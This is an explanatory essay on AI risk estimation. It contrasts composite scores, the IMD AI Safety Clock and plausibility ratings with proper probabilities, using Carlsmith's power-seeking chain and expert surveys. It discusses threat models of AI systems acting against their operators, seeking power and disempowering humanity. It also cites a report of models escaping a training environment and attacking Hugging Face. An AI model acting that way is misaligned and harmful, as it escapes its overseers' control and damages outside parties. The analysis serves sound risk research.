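In scenario B of the invented example, a laboratory system acts against its operators. A team could agree on every rating, weight and rule in the example and still not know how likely B is. B's total is 15 out of a possible 20. Dividing 15 by 20 gives 75%, but other ways of converting the total to a probability are just as easy and give very different answers.

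### Four percentages for one scenario

B's ratings are 5, 5, 1 and 4. Here are four ways to turn them into a percentage.

| Conversion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product over its maximum | 100 / 625 | 16% |
| Geometric mean over its maximum | 3.16 / 5 | 63% |
| Sum, rescaled so that the minimum is 0 | (15 − 4) / (20 − 4) | 69% |
| Sum over its maximum | 15 / 20 | 75% |

The ratings give no reason to prefer one of these over the others. A laboratory director might accept a one-in-six chance of the scenario but not a three-in-four chance. She could then keep the system running or shut it down, depending on which line of the table she read.

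Scenario D, the office spelling checker that introduces errors, has ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 2. Their sum is 6, which is 30% of the maximum, but their product is only 0.6% of the maximum. Since every rating is at least 1, dividing the sum by 20 gives every scenario at least 20%, however far-fetched it is.

A score is even easier to mistake for a probability when it runs from 0 to 1. *CORTEX* gives prompt injection in a public chat assistant a score of 0.756, which could be misread as a 76% chance. The score falls to 0.630 if the user picks a flatter curve, but that choice doesn't make an attack any less likely.

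### What a probability needs

A probability can express how strongly someone expects an event. Like the earlier hospital forecast, it needs a specified event and period. It also has to be consistent with that person's other probabilities.

Scenario B is described too loosely to have a probability. The description leaves open whether deleting a log file to hide a mistake would count as acting against the operators, and whether the scenario concerns one laboratory or all of them. A forecaster would have to settle both questions before giving a percentage, whereas a rater can give the safeguards a 4 without doing so.

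Many published percentages for AI catastrophe are also incomplete. The Swiss business school IMD lists several on the page for its *AI Safety Clock*. It attributes to Geoffrey Hinton a 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation, and to Yoshua Bengio a 10% chance of a civilisational catastrophe. The numbers match, but Bengio's has no time limit in IMD's list and covers a catastrophe that people could survive. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was more specific. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade".

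The period matters because most risks accumulate over time. If a hospital shutdown has a 4% chance each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in five years is about 18%. Scenario A, in which criminals misuse a cyber agent, has a score of 14 whether the period is one year or five.

Probabilities also have to be coherent. If only one of several outcomes can happen, for example, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Dividing the sums by 20 gives 70% for A, 75% for B and 65% for C, in which institutions come to depend on AI they can't check. These add up to 210%, so they can't be the probabilities of exclusive outcomes. Someone who treated them as fair prices for three bets, each paying $1 if its scenario happened, would spend $2.10 and get back at most $1.

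The three scenarios could all happen, so the percentages don't contradict each other. But read as probabilities, they still imply something that nobody who filled in the table meant to claim. If A has a 70% chance and B has a 75% chance, the chance that both happen must be at least 45%, because otherwise the chance that at least one happens would exceed 100%.

Dividing the products by 625 instead gives 19%, 16% and 17%, for a total of 52%. These figures pass the test, but only because they are small. They fail another test if an analyst splits scenario A into attacks on hospitals and attacks on everything else, counting each attack once. The chances that the next attack will be of each kind must add up to the chance of any attack. But the two parts could easily get the same ratings as the whole, because the agent and its safeguards are the same. Each part would then get 19%, for a total of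 38%, while the whole would still get 19%.

### Checking a probability against events

Calibration is the match between stated chances and actual frequencies, so judging it requires many forecasts. For instance, if 100 events are each given a 10% chance and 30 of them happen, the forecasts were too low.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 75% on a quarter of the days and 15% on the rest, and be right about how often it rains in each group.

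The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards the better forecaster. For each forecast, it takes the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Over many days, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, while the one who says 75% on some days and 15% on the others averages about 0.14.

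The Brier score also encourages honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 if she says so, 0.13 if she exaggerates to 30%, and 0.10 if she plays it down to 0%.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a rating total of 15, because the formula needs a probability and the total isn't one. Converting the total to a percentage first doesn't solve the problem. If observers agree on what would count as scenario B and it doesn't happen, the 16% version scores 0.03 and the 75% version scores 0.56. If it does happen, they score 0.71 and 0.06. Both versions use the same ratings, so the Brier score mainly evaluates the conversion.

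Analysts can sensibly convert a score into a probability if they have data on enough outcomes. For example, lenders can look up what share of customers with a given credit score failed to repay. There are no outcomes to look up for scenario B.

### A survey that asked for both

One recent survey collected both average severity ratings and probabilities, so the two can be compared directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

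The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no further measures specific to AI ("business as usual"), and once assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective ones.

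Written examples defined each level of harm in ten areas, including injury and privacy. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

Saeri and colleagues summarised each set of answers in two ways. They calculated mean severity by multiplying each level's number by the share of points it received and adding the results. They also calculated the average share that experts gave to "catastrophic". These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

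| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whatever the cause of the eventual harm. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. The two have the same mean severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a higher chance of catastrophe.

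The following distributions show how this can happen. The catastrophic shares are real, and the other shares are invented to give the right means.

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible (1) | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Minor (2) | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| Substantial (3) | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Severe (4) | 29.0% | 33.8% |
| Catastrophic (5) | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Mean | 3.49 | 3.49 |

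In the first column, a larger share at the top balances a larger share at the bottom, so a reader who saw only 3.49 would not know about either. In a more extreme case, a risk that is certain to be severe has a mean of 4, and so does a risk with equal chances of being substantial or catastrophic.

The mean also understates the largest harms. On this scale, a negligible financial loss is under 10,000 dollars and a catastrophic one is over 100 billion dollars. The catastrophic loss is more than ten million times as large, but it counts only five times as much in the mean.

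The gap between 21.5% and 16.6% shouldn't be taken too seriously, though, because the confidence intervals overlap and different experts rated the two risks. Of the experts, 120 claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities and 68 of competitive dynamics. The contrast between dangerous capabilities and false information is larger. The mean for false information is only 0.05 lower, but its chance of catastrophe is 8.7 percentage points lower.

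The percentages are also easier to use than the means for judging what safety measures would achieve. With practical measures in place, the mean severity of the 24 risks fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and it is hard to say whether that is a lot. The chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. A government can compare 12% with the risk it tolerates from dams or power stations and conclude that the measures aren't enough.

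### How good are the survey's percentages?

The headline result was that 18 of the 24 risks were estimated to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has checked how well calibrated these experts are.

The figures may be too high. The experts specialize in AI risk, and many may have answered because they were already worried. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they asked about disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths, so some of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined.

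The event is also rather vague. An expert thinking about financial losses and another thinking about the end of democracy could both have put 15% on "catastrophic" while expecting different futures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. Their scale also has a gap, because a $50 billion loss is too large to count as "severe" and too small to count as "catastrophic".

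The forecasts will also be difficult to score in 2030 because they depend on whether governments and organisations carry on as before or take practical measures, and only one of these can happen. If the world ends up somewhere in between, people could argue that neither set of forecasts applied.

Even so, these figures are much closer to probabilities than a score is. They have an end date, and for deaths and financial losses they have a threshold that an observer could check if people can agree on what AI caused. The rules of probability also limit what anyone can conclude from them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and multiplying 18 separate 90% chances of avoiding catastrophe to get an 85% chance of at least one would be wrong, because they expect catastrophes to be correlated. A single AI-designed pathogen, for example, could count under both dangerous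 capabilities and weapons. Taken at face value, the figures imply only that the combined chance is at least 21.5%, the highest of the individual ones.

Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* left out some of these limits when it reported that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe "before 2030". That wording shortens the period by about nine months and omits the business-as-usual assumption, without which several of the 18 fall below 10%.

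On the survey team's website, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the risks on a chart labelled "Severity × Likelihood", with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. It looks like a risk matrix, so a reader might multiply the two values, but that would count the likelihood twice. Both values come from the same 100 points, and a risk's expected severity already rises when serious harm becomes more likely.

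### Believable stories

People who rate scenarios often ask how plausible they are, and readers can easily mistake a high plausibility rating for a high probability. As with the maintenance connection added to scenario B, extra detail can make a story more believable but never more probable. For any two events X and Y,

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y, given that X happens)

The last term can't be greater than 1, so X and Y together can't be more probable than X alone.

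Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that even professionals break this rule. At a 1982 forecasting conference, they asked one group of participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it, although the first question covered a suspension for any reason.

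The same problem can arise when language models do the rating. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wanted to sort through more possible policies than any panel of people could assess. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways.

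Their method starts with short stories, averaging 342 words, about harm from AI in the United States around five years from now. A language model rewrites each story as if a particular set of policies were in force. A model that the researchers aligned with ratings from members of the public then rates the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity, magnitude (how many people the harm affects) and plausibility. The benefit of the policies is

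0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in magnitude

averaged over three stories. Plausibility isn't part of this sum. It serves only as a filter, which discards a set of policies if a story's plausibility is below 3, and this happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

That is a sensible way to use plausibility, because an absurd story is a poor basis for judging a policy. But treating a plausibility rating of 4 out of 5 as an 80% chance would be a serious mistake. A 342-word story contains many details. If it has ten, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has a 35% chance of being right. At 80% each, the chance is 11%. Still, a reader may well find the story more convincing because of those details.

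Without a probability, the method also can't properly account for prevention. Suppose a policy would make political manipulation half as common but leave each case as harmful as before. The formula has no term for frequency, so the score wouldn't change unless the rewritten story showed milder harm or fewer victims. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they recommend the method for choosing which policies deserve a proper evaluation.

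### Minutes to midnight

Clocks are another popular way to present a risk without stating a probability. IMD's AI Safety Clock presents the risk of what IMD calls uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning highly capable AI systems that act without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD (2024) launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight and moved it three minutes closer that December, citing AI agents, open-source development and closer ties between AI companies and the defence sector.

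By May 2025, the page for IMD's *AI Safety Clock* showed 24 minutes. In September, IMD (2025) advanced the clock by four minutes to 20, the largest single move so far. IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026, and its page lists no later change. Among its reasons for the March move were the release of four leading AI models within 25 days, the spread of agents in ordinary office software, and the US military's plans for AI.

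IMD publishes a general description of its method. IMD tracks three factors, which are sophistication (how well AI reasons), autonomy, and execution (how far AI can act on the physical world), and also considers regulation. A private dashboard collects material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their own judgements. The description doesn't explain how any of this becomes a number of minutes. It gives no scales or weights that an outsider could use to work out why the March move was two minutes and not one or five.

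This makes it hard to tell what should move the clock next. In March, IMD said the next move would probably depend on whether AI crossed certain thresholds, such as agents working continuously across organisations with little oversight, or models coordinating with other AI systems. In July, according to Common Dreams, OpenAI's models escaped a training environment and worked with many other agents to attack the software company Hugging Face. That looks a lot like coordination between AI systems, but no published rule determines whether it should move the clock by a minute.

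IMD acknowledges some of these limits. It does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI, and it compares trying to do so to betting on a lottery that may not have any tickets. It describes its numbers as a way to highlight trends and start discussions. But in an article for TIME a month after the launch, the clock's founder called the setting a measure of how close the tipping point was, said it rested on "hard data", and wrote that the world was "about halfway there".

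"Halfway" presumably comes from measuring over the last hour before midnight, which puts 29 minutes to midnight 52% of the way there. Measuring over a full day puts it at 98%. Like the four percentages for scenario B, the figure depends on a choice that has nothing to do with AI.

IMD modelled its clock on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced in 1947 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. Midnight stands for the destruction of human civilisation, and the clock started at seven minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's science and security board reviews the setting every year and now also considers climate change, pandemics and new technologies, including AI. In January 2026 the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, the Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026) reports in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹*.

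The two clocks can't be compared because they define midnight differently. IMD's clock is 18 minutes from a point at which uncontrolled AI *could* do significant harm, while the Doomsday Clock is 85 seconds from the end of civilisation. IMD's definition isn't entirely fixed either, since the founder described midnight in TIME as the point at which AI could bring about existential risks, which are much graver than significant harm.

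When IMD moves its clock two minutes closer to midnight, a reader can conclude that its team thinks the situation has got worse, and can judge the team's reasons. The reader can infer very little from the size of the move. Two minutes on the clock is not a period of time or a number of percentage points, and a move from 20 minutes to 18 doesn't mean that the danger has risen by a tenth. The method also doesn't support extrapolating from the clock's 11-minute advance in its first 18 months to predict midnight in the late summer of 2028.

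Whether a score rises or falls can also be hard to interpret. IMD moves the clock back when governments introduce meaningful safeguards, and it counted the 2024 veto of a California AI safety bill as a step toward midnight. The veto may have been bad news for anyone who expected the bill to pass, but it left the law unchanged and did not immediately increase the dangers from AI.

A clock can still draw people's attention, which is mainly what its makers want. It is not much use to a minister deciding how much to spend, because she would need to know how much risk a minute represents.

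### Are the probabilities any better?

Defenders of scores and clocks can reasonably reply that probabilities of an AI catastrophe may satisfy the rules of probability and still be little more than guesses. They can argue that a score is more modest because it isn't presented as a forecast. IMD takes a similar view on its page, calling most expert predictions speculative opinions and presenting its clock as more rigorous.

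*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case against these probabilities. It argues that neither past data nor theory can justify them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of civilisations that built advanced AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too weak a basis for restricting what people may do. They argue that a democratic government should be able to justify such restrictions with reasons that people can examine.

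They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because it is a poor measure of skill at judging very rare events. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.1%, her estimate is 50 times too high. But if the event doesn't happen, her penalty under the Brier score is 0.0025, too small to notice among dozens of ordinary forecasts. Counting how many of the predicted events happen doesn't help much either. If someone gives 20 unrelated disasters a 5% chance each and none of them happens, that is weak evidence of exaggeration, since it would happen 36% of the time even if every forecast were right.

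The published figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, while participants in a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite put it at roughly 3% for the whole century. There is no agreed way to find out who is closer. Bremmer (2026) adds in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* that the answer depends on when you ask, which suggests that the estimates can also change quickly.

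Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat 10% as a measurement. Their argument is strongest against a single figure offered without reasons. It doesn't support composite scores, because those scores have the same weaknesses. Scenario B's score of 15 isn't based on a set of past cases, and no tested theory justifies adding its four ratings. The people who fill in the table have the same limited knowledge as the people who give percentages.

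Individual ratings are often easier to justify than a probability. Engineers can attack a laboratory's safeguards and count how many attempts succeed, but they can't run repeated trials to find out how likely civilisation is to end. This is a reason to publish the test results and the ratings, but it doesn't justify the total, because the tests don't measure how much weak safeguards matter compared with autonomy.

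A score has consequences once an organisation acts on it. NVIDIA's categories determine how much approval a product needs, so the company is judging that some products deserve more caution than others, whether or not anyone calls that a forecast. Expressing this judgement without percentages makes it harder to check but no less important.

Decisions also depend on probabilities even when nobody states them. The 1 million dollar defence against a 50 million dollar loss, for example, pays for itself on average when the loss has more than a 2% chance of happening. Anyone who decides on those grounds whether to buy it is judging whether the chance is above 2%. A rough range may be enough to decide. If the experts' estimates run from 3% to 20%, they disagree widely about the danger but should all buy the defence. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, they at least know that their disagreement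 affects the decision. A score of 14 can't be used this way because it can't be compared with 2%.

This use of a range is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. It works only if the people giving the range can explain where it comes from. Joseph Carlsmith tries to explain his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by splitting the danger into steps and giving each its own probability, so that a critic can dispute one step at a time.

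## Chains of conditional probabilities built from the same factors

Scenario B, in which a laboratory system acts against its operators, has a rating product of 5 × 5 × 1 × 4 = 100. An analyst can also build a probability from the same four factors by multiplying four probabilities, but first has to turn each factor into an event that either happens or doesn't.

### From ratings to events

Suppose the team defines scenario B precisely as a system at one particular laboratory damaging an outside computer against its operators' wishes by the end of 2027. Four events could together produce this outcome. Their probabilities here are invented.

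| Factor | Event | Probability, given the events above it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The laboratory builds a system that can break into ordinary company networks unaided | 50% |
| Autonomy | Staff let it run for a day or more without approving its actions | 60% |
| Access | It gets a connection to the internet, with or without permission | 20% |
| Weakness of safeguards | It attacks an outside computer and the safeguards don't stop it | 30% |

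The four probabilities multiply to 1.8%. This calculation uses the chain rule, which extends the rule for two events to any number of them. For four events W, X, Y and Z,

P(W, X, Y and Z) = P(W) × P(X | W) × P(Y | W and X) × P(Z | W, X and Y)

The bar means "given that", so P(X | W) is the conditional probability of X if W happens. The rule holds for any events, related or not, and in any order. An analyst doesn't have to choose weights or decide whether to add or multiply, and can't relabel a 60% chance the way they could relabel a rating of 3.

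The conditions matter most in the access row. Someone asked only whether a system in this closed laboratory will get an internet connection might say 8%. But the third step concerns a system that can break into networks and has been running unsupervised for a day, so 20% could be reasonable. Using 8% in the chain by mistake would lower the result from 1.8% to 0.7%. Raters who score each factor separately have no obvious point at which to make this adjustment.

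The 1.8% covers only one route. It leaves out the route through people who act on the system's advice.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain for an AI catastrophe is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that certain AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

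The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith published their May 2023 results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and each running product shows the chance that a premise and all those above it are true.

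| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters (median) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
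| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised tools might do most useful work without planning of their own. On premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but doubted that every developer would respond to them. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

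Giving each premise its own probability shows where the two estimates differ. The superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely to all be true as Carlsmith did (42% against 21%). Almost all of the disagreement comes from the last three, which multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. Carlsmith considers premise 6 largely a philosophical question, so a good forecasting record may matter little there.

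The chain also shows how the estimate should change with new evidence. Someone who becomes convinced that premise 1 has come true can replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the first three premises come true, the total rises to 25%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The updated report gives the new total but keeps the six original probabilities, so readers can't tell which step he changed his mind about, and much of the benefit of dividing the estimate into steps is lost.

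The total is also very sensitive to its inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether premise 3 deserves 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The 5% is best read as a summary of one person's reasons. The highest figure he would find natural is perhaps ten times the lowest.

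Loose definitions add to the uncertainty. The superforecasters gave premise 1 an 80% chance, but on a separate question they gave artificial general intelligence only a 40% chance by the same date. Premise 1 and artificial general intelligence are defined differently, so both answers can be right, although Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a gap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

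Some critics think that chains like Carlsmith's systematically produce numbers that are too low. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

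According to the article, Silver's likely mistake was in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has survived the early contests is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at stage five should have been well above 50%. Silver seems to have estimated the late stages as if the candidate were still as weak as he looked in August.

Another cause is a reluctance to give high probabilities. Suppose an outcome needs ten steps, each with a 95% chance given the ones before it. Its true probability is about 60%. A cautious forecaster who says 85% for each step gets about 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in the same article that people can drive almost any probability toward zero by adding stages. He calls the approach "a doomed methodology".

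One surprising nomination is weak evidence that these chains usually come out too low. Events with a 2% chance do happen, and the article allows that a low estimate might have been right in August 2015. Establishing the pattern would take many chains with known outcomes. Errors can come from the numbers people put into the chain or the routes they leave out, but not from the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability.

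Carlsmith had anticipated these criticisms. To see whether the number of premises mattered, he rewrote the argument with three and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of just under 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also accepted that the product is a lower bound. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

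His main reply was that the alternatives have biases too. A person who estimates the probability of a catastrophe in one step may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong first. This is a fair point, so a forecaster should try both methods and investigate any large difference.

The number of steps seems to explain little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Nate Soares, another researcher who worries about AI catastrophe. Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021) and preferred a chain of three steps. He gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's own three-step version came to about 5%, so changing the number of steps would not resolve their disagreement about AI.

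The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for the six premises. This gap isn't enough to show the fallacy, because it could arise even if every forecaster multiplied correctly. The product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give a pair of steps 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but the median of their overall estimates is 18%. To show a bias, we would have to compare each person's own chain with that person's direct estimate, and the survey did ask forecasters about this.

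Combining alternative routes can distort an estimate in the opposite direction, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* indicates. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a true chance of 2%, the chance of at least one is 18%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% and assigns that to each route gets 40%. Analysts have a reason to list hurdles if they think the danger is low and routes if they think it is high, so a reader should check which kind of list an analyst has chosen.

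### Safeguards that fail together

Ignoring the conditions can shift the result by far more than a few percentage points. Suppose a company has four safeguards against misuse of its AI agent, each with a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%.

Now suppose the safeguards share a weakness that the company doesn't know about. In a quarter of the possible worlds, the weakness is real and each safeguard fails 90% of the time. In the other three quarters, each fails only 10% of the time. Within each kind of world, the failures are independent. The overall chance that any one safeguard fails is still

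0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

but the chance that all four fail is

0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164

That is 16.4%, about twenty times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses the right conditional probabilities.

| Safeguard | Chance of failure given that the earlier ones failed, if independent | The same, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 70% |
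| Third | 30% | 87% |
| Fourth | 30% | 90% |
| All four fail | 0.81% | 16.4% |

The second figure rises to 70% because the first failure is evidence that the company is in the bad world. Most failures happen there, so the first one raises the chance that the company is in it from 25% to 75%. Silver's mistake was similar, because each stage that Trump passed was evidence that he would pass the next.

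A composite score can't reflect the difference. Someone who rates each safeguard on its own will give it the same rating in both cases, so the sum, product or average will be the same.

The shared weakness also changes what the company should buy. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance of total failure only from 16.4% to 14.8%. A safeguard that also fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 4.9%. If all the safeguards were independent, either choice would reduce the risk by the same amount.

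Testing can reveal the problem only if the testers run the same attacks against all four safeguards and record which attacks get through each one. Suppose the two kinds of world are really two kinds of attacker, and a quarter of attackers know a trick that works on every safeguard. Testing each safeguard separately against a typical mix of attackers would find a 30% failure rate each time, just as it would if the failures were independent.

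### Capability as an input

AI risk estimates usually start with a test of what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, argues that test scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A model's success on hacking exercises doesn't show who will use it, which companies they will attack or how well those companies can recover. The paper recommends combining two jobs that are often done separately: tracing the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. It also criticizes published estimates because they tend to neglect dependence between events.

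In the invented table, a capability rating of 4 adds four points to any scenario, whereas in a risk model, a capable system raises the probability of the steps it makes easier. In scenario A, for example, it might double the chance that a criminal breaks into a network but hardly affect the chance that the victim later pays a ransom.

Much of this work adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers used for nuclear plants and the Apollo programme. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. An assessor starts from aspects of the system, such as its abilities, its specialist knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace paths from these to harms in society, break complicated scenarios into smaller parts, and record the evidence and assumptions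 behind each estimate. The workbook combines the results in a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example 1% to 10%, rather than give exact probabilities, because novel dangers have little or no history. Each band is about ten times as high as the one below, like most of the frequency levels in the transfusion study.

Broad bands lead to very broad results when an assessor multiplies them. If four steps each have a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of all four is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. That range may be enough to rule a scenario out, but it can't support a close decision.

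AI also lacks some of the conditions that made the method work in engineering. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Unlike grid equipment, an AI system might also find a way to fail that nobody anticipated. The researchers respond by searching more systematically for routes to failure and documenting assumptions. This should catch more dangers, but no assessor can be sure the list is complete.

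### A model of cyber attacks, in dollars

In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the most detailed attempts so far to put numbers into a model of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated

annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

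This looks like the threat × vulnerability × consequence formula, and every term has a unit. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so victims lose $20 million a year. If AI raised each of the four terms by 25%, the loss would rise to about $49 million, because 1.25⁴ is about 2.44.

A formula in real units can also show how much each term contributes to an increase, which weights on ratings usually don't. If the number of attackers doubles and their success rate rises by half, losses triple. On a logarithmic scale, the extra attackers account for 63% of the increase and the higher success rate for 37%. Murray and colleagues used a version of this calculation. No single term dominated across the nine scenarios, so a defender who focused only on one term, such as the damage, would often miss most of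 the change.

The chance of success is itself a chain, whose steps Murray and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics such as gaining first access, moving between machines and stealing data. They first used crime statistics, security companies' reports and expert review to estimate each value for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they asked how the values would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests.

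#### How the experts gave their numbers

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, Murray and colleagues collected estimates from human cybersecurity specialists. They approached 43, and nine took part. Each specialist estimated ten values at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 sets of answers. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay between them. The specialists then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

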